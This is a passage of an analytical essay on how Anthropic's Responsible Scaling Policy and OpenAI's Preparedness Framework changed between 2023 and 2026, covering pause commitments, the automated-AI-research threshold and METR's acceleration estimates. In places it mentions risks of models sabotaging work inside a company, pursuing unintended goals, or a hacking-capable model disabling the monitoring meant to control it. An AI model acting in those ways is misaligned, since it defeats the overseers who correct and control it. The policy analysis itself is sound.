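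In *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant objected that the decision now lay with a chief executive who had a huge incentive to release models, and that Anthropic had replaced tests fixed in advance with tests that employees design as they go. Another replied that the old policy had never fully specified its tests, and that the chief executive would only approve or reject a report arguing that a model was below the threshold. The reply is mostly right about the tests. The 2023 policy did set a pass mark of half the tasks for autonomous abilities, but it called the five tasks it listed "placeholders".

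Anthropic also lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, much like the hypothetical company in the previous section. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that its latest tests were three days late under the old rule and explains that the three-month deadline had made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones. This change does fairly well on the five tests. Anthropic named something it had learned, announced the change, and kept the rule that a fourfold increase in effective compute triggers a new assessment. However, outsiders cannot verify its account of how the deadline affected its teams.

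### Two revisions in 2025

Anthropic left ASL-4 almost blank in version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* because nobody knew what models that advanced would be like. In return, it promised to define the tests for each new level before training models at the level below. It dropped this promise in version 2.1, which took effect in March 2025. It said that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. Anthropic promised instead to reconsider its list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, and it added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes. But it still had not worked out what ASL-4 safeguards would involve. The changelog records that the old promise was dropped, whereas the update log mentions only the new one.

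Version 2.2 followed on 14 May 2025 and changed one footnote about security. Under the old wording, ASL-3 security had to stop insiders from stealing model weights, except for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, the exception covers all "sophisticated" insiders, whether or not they are working for a state. Insiders count as "sophisticated", regardless of skill, if they have access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The main text still lists "internal employees" among the attackers that ASL-3 security should stop, but since the change this has applied only to employees who don't have such access and can't request it.

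Later that month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, so it had narrowed the security requirement just before having to meet it. Its reason for the change was that terrorists would be more likely to get at a model's dangerous knowledge by tricking the public version than by stealing the weights, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. This may well be correct, but Anthropic cited no new finding and could have made the same argument in 2024. It explained the change in its changelog but called it "a minor revision" in its update log.

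### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks every developer of frontier models should do. The safeguards that would "keep catastrophic risks reliably low" are in the recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own.

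Anthropic did keep its existing protections. It promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 safeguards for models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards include classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers), limits on who can use a model without the classifiers, and security for the model's weights. Anthropic also kept an officer responsible for the policy, a channel for staff to report breaches anonymously, and a yearly outside review of whether it follows its own procedures.

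The commitments Anthropic gave up were mostly about the future. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that stronger security is now only a recommendation. Under the old policy, Anthropic expected to need ASL-4 security, meant to stop even states from stealing a model, once its models became capable enough. ASL-4 security roughly matches Security Level 4 (SL4) on a scale by the research institute RAND. Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of risks, along with its references to cyberattacks, without giving a reason.

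Anthropic replaced the pause with two kinds of document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists public goals, such as "moonshot" research into much stronger security, or finding more ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. The goals aren't binding, though Anthropic says it will grade its own progress. It also says it will try not to lower goals just because it can't meet them, which gives them slight protection against gradual weakening.

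Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the danger from all of Anthropic's public models and from any internal model that poses significant extra risks. Each report must explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help oversee the company, must both approve the report. Outside experts must review a report only if it covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out important information. A model is highly capable if, for instance, it could compress two years of AI progress into one. No Anthropic model met this description when version 3.0 came out.

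Anthropic also made three promises that depend on its rivals. It will make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if it could do so at similar cost, but won't necessarily delay a model to do this. It will delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if every close rival has strong safeguards. The table compares these promises with the earlier versions, for a model whose required safeguards are not ready. The last column applies only to highly capable models.

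| Situation | Version 1.0 (2023) | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–25) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause | Pause | Delay |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Pause | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | May lower its safeguards if the rival poses a serious risk | No promise to delay |
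| Anthropic cannot tell how safe its rivals are | Pause | Pause | No promise to delay |

The last row may be the most important, because Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Until 2026, the pause stayed in force despite such doubts. Now Anthropic must delay only if it has clear evidence of its lead or strong evidence that all its close rivals are safe, so it may continue when it is unsure.

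### The case for dropping it

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, so a careful company that pauses while others continue may achieve nothing. Pausing may even make things worse, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful company would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) also described what had and hadn't worked. The policy had led it to build better classifiers, ASL-3 had proved feasible, and other companies had adopted similar frameworks. But Anthropic had hoped that governments and rivals would act once a model crossed a threshold, and this mostly did not happen, partly because it was hard to tell when a model had crossed one. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer show that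 the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such trials end, more powerful models are available. Meanwhile, the political climate had turned against regulation.

Anthropic's final reason was that one company might be unable to reach the higher safety levels. It quotes a RAND report that describes SL5, the level meant to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible" and probably requiring help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

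Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in a long blog post. Williams and Freund quote him as calling the move away from an implied promise to pause "the biggest change" in the new version. He stressed how much work ASL-3 had taken, and thought that sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely". Williams and Freund report another justification, that the old rules created a perverse incentive. A company that declared a threshold crossed would have to stop or build security that may not be possible, so the people judging the tests would have a strong reason to find that the model fell just short. The public might then be falsely reassured, whereas without the threat of a pause, Anthropic could admit that a model was dangerous.

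The argument about incentives is the most persuasive of these, because ambiguous tests leave even honest staff plenty of room for wishful judgement. The argument about security is weaker, because RAND's verdict concerns SL5, while the standard that Anthropic moved into its recommendations for the industry is roughly SL4. Anthropic had also said in versions 2.0 and 2.2 that the safeguards its thresholds required were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning".

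### Critics, and two who came round

Some critics objected less to the new policy than to the old promise. Williams and Freund report complaints that Anthropic had let people believe the pause was binding, even though the footnote in version 2.0 made it conditional. That exception attracted little notice while Anthropic didn't need it, and the update log records no use of it. After Anthropic dropped the promise to pause, critics cited the exception as evidence that the promise had never been firm. Others replied that the original commitment was stronger than its defenders now suggested. The 2023 text supports them, since its emergency exception was narrow and the promise to pause was in bold type.

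In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credited Anthropic for its candour, arguing that breaking a commitment officially shows more integrity than breaking it silently later. But he thought the company had in effect given up on hard commitments. In a second post, he worried that nothing in the policy now ensures that Anthropic stays able to pause, or requires any check to come back clear before a release. He also worried that a company that has not prepared for a pause may not even consider one.

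Mowshowitz also expected the change to weaken commitments at other companies. Williams and Freund share this worry because many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. A rival could cite Anthropic's statement that its old promise was unrealistic and drop its own promise without adopting the Risk Reports.

Williams and Freund were "rather negative" about version 3.0 at first, mainly because it weakened the pause commitment. Such a commitment makes releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to a company's reputation, and an actual pause would have been a strong signal to governments. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies the release anyway won't have the same effect. They became more positive after studying the additions. Risk Reports cover internal models, which can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses them, and no other frontier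 company explained its decisions in such a structured way. The Roadmap makes it easier to see whether Anthropic is making progress towards its own recommendations. Existing safeguards had not become weaker, and the promise to match better ones might start a race to the top.

A comparison of three options also persuaded them. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused when necessary, but it believed it would then fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, but it would have been tempted to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise and say so. They preferred the open admission to a commitment that Anthropic would not follow in practice.

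This comparison leaves out some possibilities. Anthropic could have kept the pause as the default and allowed exceptions only with the public approval of the board and the Trust. Version 3.0 already requires both to approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk, so an approval process existed. Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. They also say that Anthropic will largely be "grading its own homework", and that it should be lobbying harder for regulation if collective action is the real problem.

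Anthropic has since tightened some of the new rules. In April 2026 it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases where it had not promised to. The addition, which Anthropic called a clarification, does not commit it to anything. Later that month it gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect in July, also requires the company to disclose each redaction. But Anthropic narrowed its February promise to show unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance. By July it promised them to at least 200 employees, with lightly redacted copies for the rest.

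### How the removal does on the five tests

Anthropic cited at least one new fact, which was that it had found thresholds much harder to judge than it had expected. This is a good reason to replace fixed thresholds with broader risk assessments, but not much of a reason to drop the pause, because Anthropic had previously responded to the same uncertainty by applying the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

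Most of the facts that bear more directly on the pause are older. When Anthropic wrote version 1.0, it already had reckless rivals in mind, and it warned that security against states would probably take new research and "multiple years of advance planning". It cited RAND's 2024 report on SL5 in version 2.0. The slow pace of government action is newer, and it makes a lone pause less likely to help. But Anthropic says that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others press on without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen".

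The timing is also awkward, because two weeks before the new version, Anthropic had written that it was becoming harder to rule out that its latest model had crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic presents the timing as a virtue, since it changed the rules before reaching the higher levels rather than after breaking them. That is certainly better, but most of its reasons for the change would have applied equally well in 2024, when the higher levels were further away.

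Anthropic does better on symmetry than most companies could, because it wrote down which developments would make it stricter. If all its close rivals adopt strong safeguards, it has to match them before going ahead with a highly capable model. The weakness is that Anthropic has to slow down only if it has strong evidence about every close rival, but needs no comparable evidence to continue.

The new documents have real value, but they serve a different purpose from the pause. Anthropic can use a Risk Report to tell the public that a model is dangerous, which may persuade a government to act, but the report can't keep the model from being stolen or misused. To address that risk, Anthropic replaced the pause with a promise to keep its ASL-3 protections, which it designed for less capable models than the ones the pause would have covered. Williams and Freund add that it is unclear whether Anthropic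 would pause even if it could not meet its remaining unilateral commitments.

Anthropic announced the change and explained it in detail, but only on the day it took effect, so outsiders had no chance to object while the old promise was still in force. Its board had to approve the change after consulting the Trust. Version 2.2 had said that the public text would be updated before any new rules took effect, while version 3.0 allows publication "prior to or on" the effective date. Anthropic had also announced version 2.0 on its effective date, so the new wording mainly matched the rule to what the company already did.

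The change in how Anthropic assesses danger therefore looks justified, but dropping the promise to pause mostly does not. The best argument for dropping it is the perverse incentive, which Anthropic could have reduced by letting outsiders decide whether a model had crossed a threshold.

### Did the exception make the removal easier?

Competition could explain both changes, even if the first did not lead to the second. The 2024 footnote and the 2026 rewrite rest on the same idea, that restraint by one company achieves little if a rival shows none. An executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anyone who believed that in 2026 had a reason to drop the pause even without the footnote.

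Lister suggested checking whether the people who make the later decision cite the earlier one. Anthropic did not cite its earlier exception. Version 3.0 even describes the previous policy as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", which overlooks the footnote containing that exception. This is evidence that the exception did not serve as a precedent inside the company, but it is not strong, because a company has little reason to advertise an exception to its old promise.

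Outsiders did cite the exception. Williams and Freund say they are less concerned than others about the loss of the pause, partly because the commitment "has always been conditional" and partly because they doubt Anthropic would ever have paused. To them, a concession that few people noticed in 2024 made the much larger one in 2026 look smaller. If Anthropic's board and staff reasoned the same way, the exception made the removal of the pause more likely.

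The footnote may also have made the removal less necessary, because it already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a reckless rival caught up, the situation Anthropic said it wanted to prepare for. Without the footnote, Anthropic would have faced the same competition with a stricter promise and might have dropped that promise sooner. Volokh's point that blocking a first step can bring about the second applies here. Even with the footnote, however, Anthropic would have had to pause if careful rivals were close behind and it could not build the security it needed.

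The case for honesty resembles the hypothetical vote on a pause rule in the first section, where purists preferred no rule to a rule with an escape clause. Version 1.0 corresponds to the strict rule, versions 2.0 to 2.2 to the rule with an escape clause, and version 3.0 to no rule. Mowshowitz is closest to the purists because he values hard commitments but would rather see Anthropic renounce one openly than break it quietly. Williams and Freund fit less well because they preferred dropping the promise even to keeping it and pausing, at least if Anthropic was right about the downsides of a pause. They might therefore have accepted the removal even if no escape clause had been added first.

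In the hypothetical vote, the purists decided the outcome. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them. The board members' rankings of the three options are not public. Purists outside the company had no vote. They could have made the removal more embarrassing, but some praised its honesty instead. The exception therefore probably did less to cause the removal than to soften the reaction to it.

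The other promise that disappeared in 2024, to manage finances so that Anthropic could afford to pause, might be a better example of a slope. A company that plans for a pause can keep cash in reserve and avoid contracts that depend on the next model. If it stops planning, each new contract makes a pause more expensive, and after sixteen months the promise to pause may look unrealistic because of the company's own decisions. Anthropic's policies do not show whether its financial planning changed after October 2024.

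## Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay a model apply only to highly capable models. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed its capability threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic can therefore change when the promises apply by redefining the threshold, without rewording the promises. It has rewritten the threshold four times since October 2024, and in November 2026 it told investors that it had met the latest version.

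Anthropic introduced the threshold because AI that does AI research could bring advances faster than the company can check them for danger.

### From one junior researcher to the whole research staff

In version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, a model reached the threshold if it could either do all the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely for Anthropic or cause a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. In version 2.1, Anthropic split these into separate thresholds with separate duties. Once a model could do the entry-level researcher's job, Anthropic had to have ASL-3 security and write an affirmative case. An affirmative case identifies the main risks from a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend, and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels.

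In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic dropped the test of whether AI could automate a junior researcher's work and kept only a form of the acceleration threshold. Five weeks later, version 3.1 again included two ways to reach the threshold, but the automation test now covered the work of Anthropic's entire research staff.

| Version | What reaches the threshold | What follows |
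|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | An entry-level researcher's work, or two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one | At least ASL-3 security; Anthropic expects to require more, and an affirmative case |
| 2.1 and 2.2 (2025), lower threshold | An entry-level researcher's work | ASL-3 security and an affirmative case |
| 2.1 and 2.2 (2025), upper threshold | Two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one | At least ASL-4 security, and probably an affirmative case |
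| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Security research, monitoring, alignment tests, stronger red-teaming, externally reviewed Risk Reports |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | The work of all Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or double the progress expected without AI's help | As in 3.0 |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | The same staff's work, or double both the progress expected without AI's help and the fastest sustained progress before it | As in 3.0 |

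The duties in version 3.0 have some substance. The monitoring plan, which Anthropic calls "eyes on everything", involves keeping logs of all critical development work and using AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. But Anthropic can do all of this before reaching the threshold, and it had launched the security research by April 2026. Reaching the threshold therefore adds less than it used to. The security against states and the "strong argument" for safety are now among the recommendations for the whole industry.

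Much of the content of the affirmative case has survived. In February, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and it had promised the same for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August spends more than sixty pages on misalignment and sets out its argument claim by claim. But Anthropic has dropped the standard that the case had to meet. It previously had to explain how it had made the risk acceptable, and now it promises to describe the risk and say whether the benefits justify it. It expects to be able to make a strong argument that its models won't commit catastrophic sabotage, but does not guarantee that it can.

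Anthropic also reversed the burden of proof. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed" it. Since version 3.0, the threshold counts as crossed only when Anthropic determines that it has been. The change matters because this ability is so hard to measure. In February, Anthropic said that Opus 4.6 was still below the junior-researcher threshold, but that this judgement was more subjective than it would like. Enough doubt of that kind would have triggered the duties under the old rule, but postpones them under the new one.

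### What it means for progress to double

A model would have reached the acceleration threshold if Anthropic observed or projected a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute in one year, roughly two years of progress at the rate Anthropic estimated in 2024. It estimated that the computing power used to train leading models was growing 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms added another 2.8-fold, and that improvements made after training added a further 3-fold. Together these increase effective compute about 35-fold a year. Because this growth compounds, two years of it give 35 × 35 = 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

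The 3-fold figure was an informal guess, but it gave outsiders a number to dispute. In version 3.1, Anthropic replaced effective compute with "AI aggregate capabilities" but did not choose a way to measure them. It also replaced the 2018–2024 average with the rate it would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to the research.

Anthropic illustrates a doubling with a simpler case, in which compute and algorithms each improve 3-fold a year, for a combined 9-fold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would make that 81-fold a year. Anthropic warns that this is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity. With the example's numbers, if AI made algorithms improve twice as fast, they would gain 9-fold a year while compute still grew 3-fold. The total would be 27-fold, or a year and a half of normal progress. To reach 81-fold with no extra compute, algorithms would have to improve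 three times as fast as before. Doubling researchers' productivity might not even double the speed at which algorithms improve, since researchers also need computing power for their experiments.

Readers had told Anthropic that the February wording could mean either kind of doubling. In April, Anthropic chose the one that is harder to reach. It wrote in its update log that this did not significantly change the substance of the policy, but in the policy's changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes".

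The July edit raised the threshold again in some cases. Suppose progress has long run at 10 points a year on some index. Research then gets harder, and the rate would fall to 5 without AI, but AI keeps it at 10. This could meet the threshold under the April wording, because 10 is double 5, but under the July wording progress would have to reach 20. Anthropic argues that the pace may only be holding steady in a case like this, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI at an ever faster rate. That is a good reason for the edit, but Anthropic also made another change in the same passage. In April it was enough that the trend "could lead to" even greater acceleration, and since July this has to seem likely. Anthropic does not mention this difference in the changelog.

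### Separating AI's share

A company's progress can also double because it hired more people or bought more chips. Anthropic therefore counts a doubling only if automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of it. No one can observe how fast the company would have progressed without AI, so someone has to estimate it.

The most thorough attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9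 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analysis methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do.

The index measures how much faster progress has become but not why. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It said this judgement was substantially uncertain.

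Whether these figures amount to a doubling depends on the baseline. If the old rate is 1 and the new rate 1.9, AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72. Without AI the rate would then be 1.18, and the actual rate is about 1.6 times that. So Anthropic is close to doubling its historical pace but well short of doubling the pace it would have without AI, and the July wording requires both. If the true figure is METR's upper bound of 2.8, both ratios pass 2. This may explain part of the disagreement about whether Anthropic had crossed the line. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's assessment that it already had, but summarised the threshold as a comparison with the historical rate alone. (Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, and had no part in the assessment.)

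All such estimates also come late. By the time a model is tested on a benchmark, the research behind it is months old, and a trend only becomes visible after several models. Outsiders see even less, because companies don't release some of their models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the usual rate. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A company that waited for a clear trend would be responding to research its models had helped with long before.

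### From "less than a factor of 2" to a threshold met

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August Risk Report that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Anthropic concluded that it had not met the threshold, though SiliconANGLE quotes it as "less confident in this assessment" than before. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company did not plan to release Model 2, an internal model apparently stronger than its best public one, but was not slowing development in general.

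*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read both versions, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. "Less than 2" was therefore true, but someone who read only the public version could not tell whether the factor was 1.97 or 1.3. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

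METR and Anthropic were closer on the conclusion itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed" the threshold by then. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved, at METR as well as at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. Under version 2.2, the same doubt might have led to the opposite conclusion, because a company that finds it plausible that it has crossed a threshold would struggle to show that it probably hasn't. On 15 July, the July wording had been in force for a week. It added a condition to the April wording and removed none, so it can only have made a crossing less likely.

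Meanwhile Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks in a prospectus. Zinner compared three versions of it. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold, judging by "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than by what it had observed in current models. The day before, in the document accompanying its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

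The two statements are compatible, since one concerns a model and the other the company's overall pace. But they leave a gap in the policy, because the acceleration route depends on pace, while the duties in version 3.4 mostly apply to highly capable models. If the threshold has been met only because the acceleration is expected, and no existing model meets it, an outside expert may not yet have a highly capable model to review. The promise to delay if Anthropic has a clear lead could still apply, because it also covers a model the company "will imminently develop". In the prospectus, Anthropic wrote only that it was "evaluating the implications".

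Outsiders cannot check the forecast. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. It had also stopped METR from publishing most of the evidence METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Helping other developers accelerate is a real danger for this threshold in particular, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research would help rivals do the same.

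### The pause on general release

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the "general release" of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause does not cover development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down but calls a pause in development "both infeasible and undesirable".

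Pausing a new model's public release keeps criminals from misusing it and costs Anthropic revenue, but it does not stop the model from helping to build its successor inside the company. When Anthropic narrowed its security standard in 2025, it explained that the danger from a model able to do a junior researcher's work was mostly sabotage by the AI within the company, not theft. The 2023 promise covered the use of a model to build its successor, because it would have stopped training.

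The pause is also voluntary, since Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on what its rivals do. Amodei describes the latest measures as first steps that Anthropic hopes "to formalize over time". Until it does, it could resume releases without changing its policy. Still, Anthropic was more cautious in November than its policy required, and a company that only wanted freedom from its commitments would have had little reason to stop releasing its best models.

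### A moving line or a better one?

A suspicious reader could conclude that Anthropic moved the threshold whenever its models came near it. It dropped the junior-researcher threshold just as that threshold was getting hard to rule out, and it added the July condition a week before the date on which METR thought the models might have crossed the threshold. The job a model must be able to do grew from that of one junior researcher to that of the whole research staff. Anthropic changed the text itself rather than only reinterpreting vague words, and most of the changes made it easier to argue that its models had not yet crossed the threshold.

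A more charitable reading is that the early definitions measured the wrong thing. A company might automate its junior researchers and find that progress barely speeds up, because computing power or senior judgement limits it. Automated research is dangerous because it could speed up progress, and the later wordings track that speedup more closely. Anthropic then declared the threshold met on the basis of a forecast, although it could have kept saying that 1.97 was below 2. Projections had counted since version 2.0, so this was less of a departure than it looks, but Anthropic did rely on one against its own apparent interest.

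Meeting the acceleration threshold had also come to require much less of Anthropic. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have needed security against states, and would have had to stop further training if that security wasn't ready. Under version 3.4, it had to continue work it had mostly begun. The determination is therefore the best evidence so far for the claim, reported by Williams and Freund, that a company will be more honest about danger if honesty does not force it to stop. The drawback is that the admission did not automatically trigger any new safeguard.

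The three changes of 2026 do not do equally well on the five tests. Anthropic dropped the junior researcher threshold after learning that it could not judge the threshold objectively. Doubts that strong could also have led it to assume the worst, as its old rule required, but it gave up that rule at the same time. The Risk Reports replaced the affirmative case as a source of information, but they are not a condition for going ahead, as the affirmative case was. Anthropic made the April change because of an ambiguity in its own wording that it could have found before publication, not because of any new fact about risk. Its update log understated the change.

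The July change has the best argument behind it. Anthropic explained it in the changelog and in a section of the next Risk Report, so readers were properly informed of it, though not before it took effect. But the argument was just as good in 2024, and nothing suggests that Anthropic would have lowered the threshold if the puzzle had supported lowering it. METR's eleven weeks at the company, which came after all three decisions, are the strongest outside check on any of them.

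Some evidence suggests that one rewording led to the next. Once Anthropic had replaced a fixed multiple with a comparison to a world without AI, it had to decide what to do when research slows down, and its July changelog refers to "further issues that have come up in discussion". But the same issues could have come up simply because the threshold was getting closer, which made a precise definition more necessary.

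Anthropic could have refined the upper threshold without removing the lower one. Since version 3.0, every version has included its suggestion that it "may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with less demanding safeguards. The junior-researcher threshold was at least earlier, and it mainly required a written argument, which Anthropic was already close to producing.

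## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has rewritten its Preparedness Framework once, in April 2025, and in August 2026 it said it would do so again. It never withdrew its promise to stop developing a model that becomes too dangerous, but the 2025 version didn't specify which safeguards would allow development to continue. OpenAI had to decide this in the summer of 2026, when a model that might have been that dangerous was nearly ready for release.

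### Four ratings and two limits

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered cyberattacks, persuasion, weapons of mass destruction, and autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research without help. In each area, OpenAI would rate a model low, medium, high or critical, both with and without safeguards. It would release a model only if every rating with safeguards was medium or below, and continue developing it only if every rating with safeguards was high or below.

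OpenAI could therefore still release a model that was rated high before safeguards were added. If a model could break into well-protected systems on its own, OpenAI could train it to refuse such requests and then test it again for ways around the refusals. It could release the model if it now did little more than help attackers do faster what they could already do, which was roughly the definition of a medium rating. OpenAI added in a note that limiting a model to trusted users might also be enough.

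In one of OpenAI's worked examples, staff forecast that a model will become critical for cybersecurity within six months. Based on that forecast alone, OpenAI stops training the model until it has safeguards that would keep the rating at high, and outside auditors confirm that they are good enough.

OpenAI also promised independent audits of its ratings, yearly safety drills, and new tests whenever effective compute doubled. A preparedness team would report monthly to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that could advise the company's leaders but not block them. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, was pleasantly surprised by the document but thought that the critical thresholds were too high and that the framework would work only if OpenAI kept to its spirit.

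### The 2025 version

OpenAI (2025) restated both limits in an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Two months later, it replaced them with version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Low, medium, high and critical, with and without safeguards | High and Critical, for a model's abilities before safeguards |
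| Condition for release | A rating of medium or below with safeguards | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Condition for further development | A rating of high or below with safeguards | At Critical, a halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
| Critical in cybersecurity | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across all software projects", or inventing and carrying out attacks on hardened targets | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or the same second route |
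| Critical in biology | Several routes, including helping anyone at all to make a known weapon | The other routes only |
| Critical in AI research | Fully autonomous research, such as finding a twofold gain in efficiency | A superhuman AI researcher, or five times the 2024 pace for several months |
| Persuasion | One of the four areas | Outside the framework |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Part of one of the four areas | Under study, with no thresholds |
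| Models acting against their developers' wishes | One sentence, about critical models | Separate safeguards, including for large-scale internal use |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of ratings | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and testers are available |

The old rule had already allowed OpenAI to release a High model with safeguards, so the bigger change was in how it would judge those safeguards. OpenAI called its earlier method of repeating the ability tests on the protected model "flawed". The criticism is fair, because banning suspicious accounts or alerting staff quickly can reduce misuse without lowering the model's test scores.

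OpenAI had defined "medium" but did not define "sufficiently minimize". Under version 2, the Safety Advisory Group reads a report on the planned safeguards and decides whether they are sufficient. OpenAI's leaders can then accept any remaining risk. OpenAI also added a competitor clause.

Version 2 made the Critical threshold easier to reach in cybersecurity, which made the rule stricter, and harder to reach in AI research. In cybersecurity, a model no longer has to be able to break into all software, which no model is likely to do. In AI research, a model that found a twofold efficiency gain by itself would have been Critical in 2023, but under version 2 it would have to be a superhuman researcher or speed up the whole company's progress fivefold.

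OpenAI specified almost nothing for the Critical level except that, in all three areas it now tracked, development would halt until it had specified suitable safeguards. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. This default is strict, because development has to stop for as long as there is no standard for those safeguards. However, OpenAI would write that standard itself while wanting to continue development, and it did not promise to write it before a model needed it or to let outsiders approve it.

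The new rules on internal use were a clear improvement. A model that is very good at hacking could disable the monitoring that OpenAI relies on to control every other risk, even before any customer uses the model. OpenAI therefore required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. The text did not make fully clear whether this applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods, which became an issue with GPT-5.3-Codex in 2026.

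### OpenAI's reasons and the critics' replies

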